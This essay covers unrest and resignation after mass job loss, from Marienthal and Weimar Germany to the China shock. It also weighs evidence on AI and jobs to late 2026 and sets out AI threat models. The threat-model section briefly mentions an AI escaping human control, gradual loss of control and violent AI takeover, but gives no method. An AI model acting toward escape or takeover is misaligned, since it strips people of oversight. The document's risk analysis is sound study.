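Marienthal is also a problem for Voth's explanation of Captain Swing. He told a Swiss newspaper that unrest requires large-scale job losses among people with strong common interests, in the same place and at the same time (Wyler, 2026, *What history can teach us about AI backlash*). The village met all these conditions and stayed quiet. One likely reason is that the villagers had nothing to gain from a riot. A farmer whose threshing machine was destroyed had to hire labourers again, but workmen were already demolishing the Marienthal factory, and the villagers' only remaining money came from a government that could cut it off.

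### Who voted for Hitler

Germany had about six million registered unemployed in early 1932, and its economy had shrunk by more than a quarter in three years. The Nazis' share of eligible voters rose from less than 3 per cent in December 1924 to 15 per cent in September 1930 and 31 per cent in July 1932. *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) used election results and census data for 681 districts to test the common assumption that the unemployed put Hitler in power.

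Ballots were secret, so how the unemployed voted has to be inferred from district totals. Suppose a district has 1,000 voters, 200 of them unemployed. If 400 people vote Nazi, anywhere from none to all 200 of the unemployed could be among them. If 900 people vote Nazi, at least 100 of the unemployed must have. King and colleagues calculated these limits for every district and used a statistical model to estimate where within them the true figure lay. They describe their answers as uncertain because they had to estimate 30 unknown numbers for each district from 11 known totals.

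Researchers found that unemployed Germans gave the Nazis less support than the average voter did. Many turned to the Communists, who promised them more, and in Protestant areas some also chose the Social Democrats. The strongest swing to the Nazis came from people whom the Depression had made poor but who were unlikely to lose their jobs, such as shopkeepers, small farmers and relatives working in family businesses. These people had little use for unemployment benefits and feared Communist plans to take over private property. In Catholic areas, many farm and domestic workers stayed with the Centre Party, which the Church supported.

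The size of the swing is less certain than its direction. The estimates imply that more than 90 per cent of the self-employed in Protestant areas with high unemployment voted Nazi in July 1932, which is hard to believe, because some must have stayed at home or chosen another party. More plausible estimates of how individuals changed their votes suggest that, in Protestant areas, about half of those who had not voted in 1930, or had voted for a minor party, chose the Nazis in July 1932.

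The unemployed still contributed to the collapse of democracy. After both elections in 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats in parliament, so the democratic parties could not form a majority.

Government cuts made the situation worse. The last coalition with a parliamentary majority fell in March 1930 after a quarrel over how to pay for unemployment insurance. Over the next two years Chancellor Heinrich Brüning, ruling largely by emergency decree, cut benefits and wages and raised taxes. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues (2021) compared about a thousand districts and a hundred cities, and found that where austerity was harsher, death rates were higher and the Nazis did better. The pattern held between neighbouring districts on either side of a state border, so the depth of the local slump is less likely to explain it.

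Bank failures had a similar effect. Incomes fell more in towns whose firms depended on Danatbank, a large bank that collapsed in July 1931, and the Nazi vote share rose by up to 2.5 percentage points more there. Differences of a few points between places cannot show that Hitler would have failed if Brüning had spent more or saved the bank.

Germany is the strongest case of political rupture after mass job loss, but voters alone did not bring Hitler to power. The Nazi share of eligible voters fell to 26.5 per cent in November 1932, and the party was short of money. Conservative politicians persuaded President Paul von Hindenburg that they could control a government led by Hitler, and he appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933.

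### The China shock

In 2000 the United States permanently guaranteed China the low tariffs it gave most other countries, and in 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization. Imports from China surged, and American manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 2000 to under 12 million in 2010. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2016) attributed 2 million to 2.4 million job losses between 1999 and 2011 to Chinese competition, including losses at suppliers and other local businesses. These losses were small relative to national employment, but they were concentrated in places that made furniture, clothing, toys or electronics.

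David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) used this concentration to measure the effects of Chinese imports. They divided the country into 722 local labour markets and calculated how exposed each one's industries were to Chinese competition. For example, if furniture imports from China rise by $10,000 for every American furniture worker, an area where a tenth of workers make furniture has an exposure of $1,000 per worker. To exclude changes in American demand, they used China's sales to eight other rich countries to predict its sales to the United States.

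Each extra $1,000 of exposure per worker over a decade reduced manufacturing employment by about 0.6 per cent of the working-age population, or 600 jobs in an area with 100,000 working-age adults. Wage income fell by about $550 a year per adult, while government payments rose by only about $58 per person. The federal programme for workers who lost jobs to trade accounted for 23 cents of that, and medical, retirement and disability benefits accounted for more.

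Economists had expected workers to move or change industries within a few years. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found that the damage to local employment and income was still visible in 2019, almost a decade after the growth in Chinese imports had levelled off, and that few people had moved away. In later work with other economists, they found that total employment in the affected places recovered, but the new jobs were in services such as health care and retail. These jobs went mostly to young people, women and immigrants, and few former factory workers got them.

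Justin Pierce and Peter Schott (2020) compared American counties by their exposure to the tariff decision of 2000. More exposed counties had higher death rates from suicide and related causes, including drug overdoses, especially among white men. These counties also had fewer fatal heart attacks. Marienthal's doctor had likewise seen adults' lungs improve at first, once they no longer breathed the dust of the mill.

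But job loss was not the main cause of America's overdose epidemic. Christopher Ruhm (2019) estimated that local economic decline explained less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths between 1999 and 2015, and that the supply and type of drugs mattered much more.

The shock also changed how people voted. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi (2020) found that exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those without one became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. They also calculated that Donald Trump would have lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and the 2016 election, if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. Trump won each of these states by less than a percentage point, so other small influences could also have decided the result.

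The China shock is mainly a case of slow harm. Whether it also led to political rupture depends on what counts as a lasting change of political order. Both parties abandoned their support for freer trade with China, but elections and courts continued to work.

### Why the cause of a layoff matters to voters

Voters react differently when a job is lost to a foreign factory than when it is lost to a machine, though the worker may suffer equally. Leonardo Baccini, Costin Ciobanu and Krzysztof Pelc had 3,500 Americans read a scenario in which 1,000 people were laid off because of automation, offshoring (moving jobs abroad) or bankruptcy. According to McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026), people wanted politicians to step in after automation or offshoring, but not after a bankruptcy. Only offshoring made them more likely to favour a leader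 who would use force, ignore the rules or push through divisive policies.

The most natural explanation is that offshoring gives people a foreign country to blame, but the researchers have not yet tested this. Their respondents were also reading about strangers, and nobody in the experiment voted. Real job losses to machines do seem to change votes. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) found that western Europeans in jobs more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right. This can happen even if voters don't blame the robots, because a politician can direct their discontent towards immigrants or foreign trade.

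Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked why no party had made AI a prominent issue. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who saw no political message, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene, and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition about automation and AI.

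Other respondents read a short statement by a fictional politician. Pessimistic statements raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. Optimistic or balanced statements made them about 3 points less willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation and polarisation, which may explain why parties avoided the subject.

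That conclusion is too broad, because the pessimistic message, which an angry politician would be most likely to use, had no clear effect either way on willingness to sign a petition. The statements also increased polarisation among some groups, including people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI and people without work. About 43 per cent of all respondents said they would sign, but only about 3 per cent did. The effects on policy preferences had disappeared about two months later, when the researchers questioned some respondents again. A single paragraph from an invented politician is a weak test of what a real one could achieve over years, especially after large layoffs.

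### What relief, new work and leaders changed

Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare becomes more important as technology destroys more jobs, because the people who lose out need a share of the gains. The German evidence on austerity supports him, and in Marienthal a few schillings a month seem to have kept many families from falling apart. But relief did not give the villagers anything to do. Forty years later, in a foreword to the English edition of the Marienthal study, Lazarsfeld contrasted Austria, where the unemployed received money and sat idle, with the United States, where the government gave many of the unemployed work.

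The United States is a useful comparison with Germany because about a quarter of its workers were unemployed in 1933, yet its democracy survived. President Franklin Roosevelt's largest work programme employed about 8.5 million people over eight years and probably helped, although it did not begin until 1935, after the worst of the Depression. The United States also had a much older democracy, and King and colleagues cite research that attributes the difference to Americans' optimism about their own prospects and the weaknesses of the German constitution.

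Leaders also influence whom people blame. Communists, Nazis and Social Democrats gave unemployed Germans different explanations for the same Depression, and in 2016 Trump told American factory towns that foreign countries were to blame. In Marienthal the old party kept its voters but gave them little to hope for. The researchers noted only that a local branch of the Nazi Party had recently opened.

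New work weakened the link between job loss and unrest most in England, where labourers near manufacturing towns could find jobs there. American factory towns eventually gained jobs too, but these usually didn't go to the people who had lost theirs. Lazarsfeld suspected that Hitler's movement owed part of its early success to housing unemployed men in barracks and keeping them busy with paramilitary training. This is compatible with the voting evidence, because a party can recruit activists from a group that mostly votes against it.

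Jahoda went back to Marienthal in late 1933, when Austria's new authoritarian government was pushing unemployed people into a "Voluntary Work Service". She opposed almost everything else the regime did, but she supported the scheme because she thought only some kind of work could overcome the villagers' resignation.

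## Job loss from AI: forecasts and evidence to late 2026

Nobody yet knows whether AI will cause job losses on the scale of the Depression or the China shock. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the best-known forecast that it could. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). About 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November 2026. A rate of 10 per cent would mean about 17 million, and 20 per cent about 34 million.

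Amodei has changed his emphasis several times since, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that when AI does 90 per cent of a job, people may expand the remaining 10 per cent until it fills their day. A month later he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

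Other forecasts also come with dates. *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a Deloitte survey of finance chiefs, and *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) collects official and bank forecasts. None of the forecasts below has reached its final deadline.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Made | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
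| Amodei | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Steve Bannon, former Trump adviser | AI job losses will be a major issue in the presidential campaign | May 2025 | November 2028 |
| World Economic Forum | AI and information processing will displace about 9 million jobs worldwide and create about 11 million | 2025 | 2030 |
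| McCrory | AI will not make US unemployment noticeably higher | July 2026 | July 2027 |
| British finance chiefs | 52% expect AI to cut their firm's headcount | October 2026 | October 2027 |
| US Congressional Budget Office | Unemployment of 4.5% | 2026 | 2027 |

### Forecasts of unrest

Amodei forecasts direct damage in the form of job losses. He also worried about politics, because he thinks democracy depends on ordinary people having economic value they can withhold, but he did not predict riots. Others, including many members of the public, have predicted a violent reaction.

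In April 2026 the polling firm Opinium questioned 2,000 people in the United Kingdom for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Twenty-two per cent chose the statement that AI would eliminate jobs so fast that it would cause civil unrest, 31 per cent thought it would eliminate jobs too slowly to cause unrest, 16 per cent thought society would adapt without major disruption, and 31 per cent didn't know. The share expecting unrest was 34 per cent in a separate sample of university students and 10 per cent among employers.

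In all three statements, unrest depends on speed. Someone who expected rapid, enormous job losses followed by resignation, as in Marienthal, could not choose any of them. In the same survey, 57 per cent said that AI would lead to widespread unemployment. Even if that group included everyone who predicted unrest, three in five of its members did not predict it. The respondents were also guessing how other people would behave, and people tend to expect more disorder from others than from themselves.

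Darren Jones, a former British cabinet minister, warned in September of a "populist backlash", according to International Business Times UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026). Such a backlash would be a political rupture at most. The Canadian political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues that AI creates the conditions that have historically preceded political violence, according to Wilkins's *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis, Will the Public Explode Into Violence?* As executives hire more bodyguards, he expects attackers to turn to researchers, electricity substations and local politicians who approved data centres. A handful of people could carry out such attacks while everyone else went to work, so the attacks would be weak evidence of a general breakdown.

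### How Stanford researchers measured the 19 per cent gap

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no evidence that AI had displaced workers across the economy. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent in the sample as a whole and about 4 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI.

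AI exposure is the degree to which AI can do, or is already doing, an occupation's tasks. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, rated whether a language model could halve the time each task takes, and the researchers based their main measure on these ratings. They ranked occupations by this measure and divided them into fifths.

The gap appears among workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

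The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and has widened since. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them had exposed jobs at the start, so the fall of 11 per cent amounts to less than 0.6 per cent of all the jobs in the sample. It happened mostly because employers hired fewer young people, while the rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell.

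### Rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They tested several other explanations by comparing employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The table gives the difference after allowing for each explanation.

| Allowing for | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 |
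| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 is a poor explanation, because rates mainly affect industries such as construction, where exposure to AI is low. A slump in technology hiring does not explain much either, because the gap hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations. Remote work is harder to dismiss. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that it accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and weak hiring of young people.

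Education is the most serious alternative explanation. Exposed jobs mostly employ graduates, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared, which would make employers reluctant to hire them with or without AI. But AI may also be best at the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring to a job, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Education also does not readily explain why, among occupations with few graduates, exposed ones declined while unexposed ones grew. Half of the original difference is a reasonable lower estimate, but the last figure in the table is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

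The timing also casts some doubt on AI as the cause. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and began to lose ground in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. By late 2022 they had only returned to their earlier position, and they later fell about 17 points below it. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by the same researchers, reported that the decline became significant only in 2024 after allowing for changes affecting each firm as a whole. This later date makes AI a more plausible cause, since few firms could have reorganised their hiring within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

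The best evidence that AI contributed to the fall in young people's employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. The fall was largest in occupations where users mainly handed tasks over, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly worked with the model. It is not obvious how interest rates or remote work would produce that pattern.

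The 19 per cent figure, however, covers only ADP's clients, which are larger than the average employer. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial firms and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. Some young people may have found work at smaller firms instead.

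### The Dallas Fed and Anthropic studies

Two other teams used the government's monthly household survey, which covers workers at firms of every size but includes few young people in any one occupation. In January 2026 Atkinson and Yamco reported in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas) that the share of 20- to 24-year-olds working in the most exposed third of occupations had fallen from 16.4 per cent in November 2022 to 15.5 per cent in September 2025. Even if everyone missing from those jobs had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

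Atkinson and Yamco traced the decline to people entering or returning to the labour market, not to layoffs. The decline is easy to miss in unemployment figures because the survey records an unemployed person's last job, not the one they want. A computer science graduate who last worked in a café and cannot find work as a programmer therefore counts as an unemployed café worker, and unemployment among programmers does not rise.

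In March 2026 the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory presented their own measure of exposure to AI as an early-warning system, and found "limited evidence" of an effect on joblessness so far, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026). They gave more weight to tasks people already used Claude to automate at work than to tasks AI could do in theory. Unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers had not risen detectably relative to workers with no exposure, and the method should detect a difference of about one percentage point. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14 per cent, a barely statistically significant result, while older workers showed no such fall.

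Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees its products and can observe only its own users. But its results broadly match those of the Dallas Fed, which doesn't sell AI. When McCrory updated the analysis in July, he again found no rise in unemployment among exposed workers relative to others, though hiring of young workers had weakened.

### The figures for November 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 per cent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that economists' reactions ranged from "awesomely strong" to "shockingly weak". The employer survey behind the jobs figure has a margin of error of more than 100,000, so the result is consistent with no change or a modest gain. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses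 lost 31,000 jobs, and AI can do little of that work. Investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people who are working or looking for work) who have no job and have recently looked for one. People who stop looking are no longer counted as unemployed or as part of the labour force, so the rate falls even though nobody has found work. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. Unemployment fell over the same year from 7.8 million people (4.5 per cent) to 6.9 million, about as much as the labour force did, so the number of people with jobs hardly changed. If those 1 million people had stayed in the labour force and looked for work, the rate would have been about 4.5 or 4.6 per cent, no better than a year earlier.

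This does not show that a million people gave up looking for work because of AI. Workers are retiring, and economists quoted by Carbonaro also blame lower immigration. A smaller workforce needs fewer new jobs to stay fully employed. The share of all adults who have a job is a useful check, because people who stop looking for work still count in the total. Gould's *A weakening labor market* reports that this share did not change in November. Retirement lowers it too, so economists usually look at people aged 25 to 54. In July McCrory noted that the share of this group in work was close to its highest in decades.

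### How the public has reacted

People are worried about AI, but most still use it or at least live with it. London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*, published in June 2026, reports that half of Americans feared they or someone in their household could lose a job to AI. In Britain, 69 per cent of the King's College London sample worried about the economic effects of AI job losses, but YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use it every week. Britons want fairly conventional measures from government. Two-thirds favour close regulation of AI companies, and more than half support both retraining and a tax on firms that replace workers, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*.

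In 2024 Battiston and colleagues asked why no party had made AI a prominent issue. Two years later, according to the law firm WilmerHale, American candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Bannon had expected jobs to become a major issue only in 2028. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so there is little sign yet of a political rupture.

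Data centres have provoked the most organised opposition. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counted 142 activist groups in 24 states and estimated that opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents mostly object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. Few of them have lost a job to AI, so these protests cannot show how the unemployed would behave.

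Wilkins reports that a 20-year-old firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but does not say that the attacker had lost a job. Wilkins also notes that Altman, who said in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going away, full stop", now says "jobs doomerism" is probably wrong in the long term. Altman may have changed his mind or be trying to calm people down.

### What a real shock would look like

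Amodei's forecast could still come true despite low unemployment in late 2026, because unemployment can rise quickly. In the United States it rose from 5 to 10 per cent between the end of 2007 and October 2009. At that speed, a rise from 4 to 10 per cent would take a little over two years, so it could start as late as March 2028 and still be complete by his deadline.

On present trends, his forecast for entry-level jobs is further from being met. The Stanford gap grew by four points in eleven months, and at that pace it would reach about 36 per cent by May 2030, short of the half he predicted. But a straight-line projection is unreliable for a technology improving this fast, and firms that have barely begun to use AI may change their hiring abruptly.

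Massenkoff and McCrory calculated that if employers laid off the most exposed tenth of all workers, unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers would rise from 3 to 43 per cent, and the national rate from 4 to 13 per cent. Their method should also detect an office workers' version of the 2007–09 recession, which would double unemployment in that group from 3 to 6 per cent.

Smaller warning signs would probably come first, such as the gap spreading from people in their early twenties to those in their thirties and forties, or a fall in the share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work. Rising layoffs in exposed occupations while builders and care homes kept hiring would point to AI more clearly than a general slump would. National data show no such rise, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs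 among graduates in exposed jobs.

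## What the record implies for AI threat models

Forecasts of job losses from AI usually specify how many people will lose their work but not what they will do next. Forecasts about deepfakes and cyberattacks often describe the attack in detail and then jump to social collapse. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a danger would lead to harm, so it has to include how people would respond.

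*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early threat model for AI as a chain of five steps. Someone develops a capability, other people get access to it, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. In the paper's example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails, gets into an arms manufacturer's computers and sells its secrets to a foreign state, which uses them in ways that kill people. The last step can include several outcomes that each need their own evidence. For election manipulation, it includes both a result that misrepresents the voters and the political instability that might follow.

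### Six steps from capability to lasting harm

Dividing that final stage makes the historical cases easier to apply. The table does this for an attack on a power grid.

| Step | Example | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI model can find a way into the control systems | Tests of models |
| Incident | Somebody uses it against a real grid | Records of past attacks |
| Direct damage | A region loses power for weeks | Engineering studies |
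| Public reaction | People help neighbours, leave, loot or stop working | Past blackouts and disasters |
| Official reaction | The government cuts off networks, sends troops or retaliates | Past crises |
| Lasting harm | Deaths, poverty, lost trust or a new political order | Death rates, earnings and surveys, often years later |

The probability of each step in a threat model depends on the steps before it. If a scenario includes several weeks without power, the relevant figure is the probability of social breakdown after an outage that long, not how often blackouts in general lead to disorder.

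Threat models often leave out how the people in charge will react, though the historical cases give more reason to worry about them than about crowds. Elite panic is one danger, but sensible precautions can also do damage. Colonial Pipeline's managers shut down the pipeline after a ransomware attack in 2021, and India's lockdown sent millions of workers home on foot.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies the same concern to an AI system that escapes human control. Containing it might require governments to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure, so society would need to survive the emergency measures as well as the AI. It is unclear whether existing plans could cope with losing that infrastructure nationwide. Turning off a country's data centres or telephone networks would probably kill people for the same reasons that blackouts do, even if the public behaved perfectly.

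### Which models need the public to break down

The harm from Chesney and Citron's imagined video of officials announcing a missile strike depends entirely on panic, because a video destroys nothing by itself. Forecasts that AI will take jobs so fast that riots follow also depend on public order breaking down. Amodei's forecast does not depend on this, because people who lose their income suffer whether or not they riot.

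Other threat models depend even less on how the public reacts. A pathogen designed with AI would kill people whether or not they panicked. Public fear might even reduce the number of deaths, since in 2020 people cut their contacts before governments told them to. Bernardi and colleagues also describe a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better than people. Nobody needs to intend harm for AI to end up making important decisions on a large scale that no human is in a position to check.

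| Threat model | Main source of harm | Does it need panic or breakdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake emergency broadcast | People's reaction to a false warning | Yes |
| Job losses that cause civil unrest | Disorder on top of lost income | Yes |
| Job losses alone | Lost income, health and skills | No |
| Fakes that swing an election | A result the voters did not want | No |
| Cyberattack on power or hospitals | Loss of the service | Only if the forecast is social collapse |
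| Engineered pathogen | Disease | No |
| Gradual loss of control to AI | Bad decisions that nobody can reverse | No |
| Violent AI takeover | The AI system's own actions | No |

Gradual loss of control is most likely if people stay calm and keep cooperating, as they did in the Arup fraud. Evidence that the public rarely panics therefore doesn't make such threat models less plausible, and may make them slightly more so.

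### What happens when the breakdown step shrinks

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the estimate of breakdown can matter. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that somebody attacks a power grid with the help of AI, a 0.5 chance that the attack then causes a blackout lasting weeks, and a 0.6 chance that such a blackout leads to breakdown. The chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9 per cent. A planner might cut the last number to 0.05 because of how people behaved in the Blitz and in Puerto Rico, which would reduce the result to 0.75 per cent, a twelfth of the original.

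The chance of the blackout itself stays at 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent. Similarly, a pathogen with a 0.3 chance of release and a 0.5 chance of then spreading around the world would carry a 15 per cent risk of a pandemic, however well people behaved.

The smaller number also changes which precautions are worth most. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the blackout kills 10,000 people and breakdown would kill another 100,000. Under the first estimate, expected deaths are 1,500 from the blackout and 9,000 from breakdown. Under the second, expected deaths from the blackout stay the same, but those from breakdown fall to 750. A planner whose first priority was soldiers to guard supermarkets should now think first about generators and patients who use breathing equipment at home.

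Multiplying the probabilities along one route to a harm can also understate the risk by leaving out other routes. If officials' mistakes had an independent 0.2 chance of doing as much damage as breakdown, the chance of at least one of the two after a blackout would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.8), or 24 per cent. The overall risk would be 3.6 per cent, nearly five times the 0.75 per cent the planner calculated by considering only crowds.

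### How much ten calm cases can show

History alone cannot justify the figure of 0.05. The record includes ten severe shocks: the bombing of Britain, Germany and Japan, the war in Ukraine since 2022, the Covid-19 pandemic, NotPetya, the blackouts of 2003 and 2025, Hurricane Maria and the China shock. Each did great harm, but none by itself caused a general collapse of public order.

If collapse follows such shocks at a fixed rate *r*, the chance of seeing ten independent cases without a collapse is (1 − *r*)^10. That chance is 5 per cent when *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26, so ten calm cases are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collapse rate as high as 26 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 5 per cent at the same confidence would take 59 calm cases in a row. Using 0.26 as the last number in the invented chain gives a risk of 3.9 per cent, which is less than half the original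 9 per cent but five times the optimistic estimate.

The best guess is lower than the upper limit of 26 per cent. Laplace's rule, a common rule of thumb, adds one imaginary collapse and one imaginary calm case to the ten real ones, which gives a rate of one in twelve, or about 8 per cent. The 26 per cent limit also assumes that the cases are independent, but three of them belong to the same war. If the ten carry only as much information as five independent cases, the limit rises to 45 per cent.

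The ten cases are not a random sample, either. They are well documented partly because the police, statisticians and universities in those countries kept working, which a real collapse would have prevented. It would be equally reasonable to include Baghdad in April 2003, where the police disappeared as American troops took the city and looters stripped ministries and hospitals. On the other side, Quarantelli's nearly 700 field studies are a much larger sample, but they mostly concern local disasters in which people could expect outside help.

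Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who examined the election deepfakes of 2024, argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that a well-founded probability needs either a set of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. This is a good reason not to base policy on a figure such as 3.9 per cent, but the arithmetic behind it is still useful for finding which step a forecast depends on and how much evidence it would take to change it.

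### Five ways an AI shock could differ

**Speed** matters more for institutions than for crowds. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, because firms have to redesign their work around a new technology. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to gain much from electricity. If AI took jobs in two or three years, the losses would come much faster than in the China shock, leaving less time for retraining and relief. In a follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adapt. But sudden onset alone is a weak reason to expect panic, because fires, earthquakes and explosions are also sudden and seldom cause it.

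**Simultaneous shocks** are a more serious difference. Most places that coped had help from areas that still worked, as Puerto Rico did from the mainland. Where several shocks came together, as bombing and hunger did in Japan in 1945, people's behaviour changed more. Failures in one system also hold back recovery in others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives the example of New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail.

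AI might also bring a shock with no clear end. Londoners could hope that the raids would stop, but a worker whose occupation has disappeared has no similar end to wait for. The closest cases are Marienthal and the American factory towns, where people became resigned, fell ill or changed how they voted. These cases give more reason to expect slow harm or political rupture than panic.

**Damage to the means of coordination** is harder to judge. People on the stairs of the World Trade Center could see and hear those beside them, which no deepfake could have disrupted. But a guarantee to bank depositors or an instruction to evacuate works only if people believe a distant official. AI could make it easier to fake such messages and to doubt genuine ones. So far governments have usually corrected fakes within minutes or hours, as Zelensky did in 2022, but they had working communication networks.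 No past case shows how people would respond if a cyberattack cut communications while fakes circulated.

Finally, unlike a hurricane, **an adversary can adapt**. The hackers who cut off Ukrainian power in 2015 also jammed a call centre, and an AI system could try thousands of tactics and repeat whichever worked. Bombing is the best historical comparison, since air forces also changed their tactics. They spent years and enormous sums trying to break civilian morale, and even when morale fell, people mostly kept working. AI would make such attempts much cheaper, but it is not clear that cost was what limited the bombers.

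These differences are good reasons to put the probability of the breakdown step above 0.05, especially for several long shocks at once, but they are not evidence for 0.6. Justifying an estimate that high would require identifying which difference raises the probability that much, and what would show that it had begun to do so.

### Harms that add up

Some researchers think that a single shock is the wrong thing to study. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two kinds of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. One is decisive, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. The other is accumulative, in which many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

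Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then AI-driven cyberattacks black out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can no longer coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh's story depends on social breakdown, which blackouts alone have seldom caused. But its blackout hits a society that already has mass unemployment and little trust, so it is more like New York in 1977 than in 2003. That makes the riots much more believable than in a typical cyber-doom scenario. The later steps, from riots to world war and from war to permanent collapse, have much less support.

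Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. The pandemic is an awkward example because, although it showed how fast a shock can cross the world, food, power and payments in rich countries kept working.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, reaches a similar conclusion with less reliance on riots. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that AI harms could each weaken society's ability to deal with the others, in four ways:

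- Unemployment and inequality could turn people against the political system, including frustrated members of the would-be elite who can lead a revolt.
- Responding to constant attacks and accidents could exhaust governments and leave the public weary of disasters.
- Rich people could protect themselves from the harms and so have little reason to stop them.
- Disinformation and rapid change could make it hard to agree on what is wrong.

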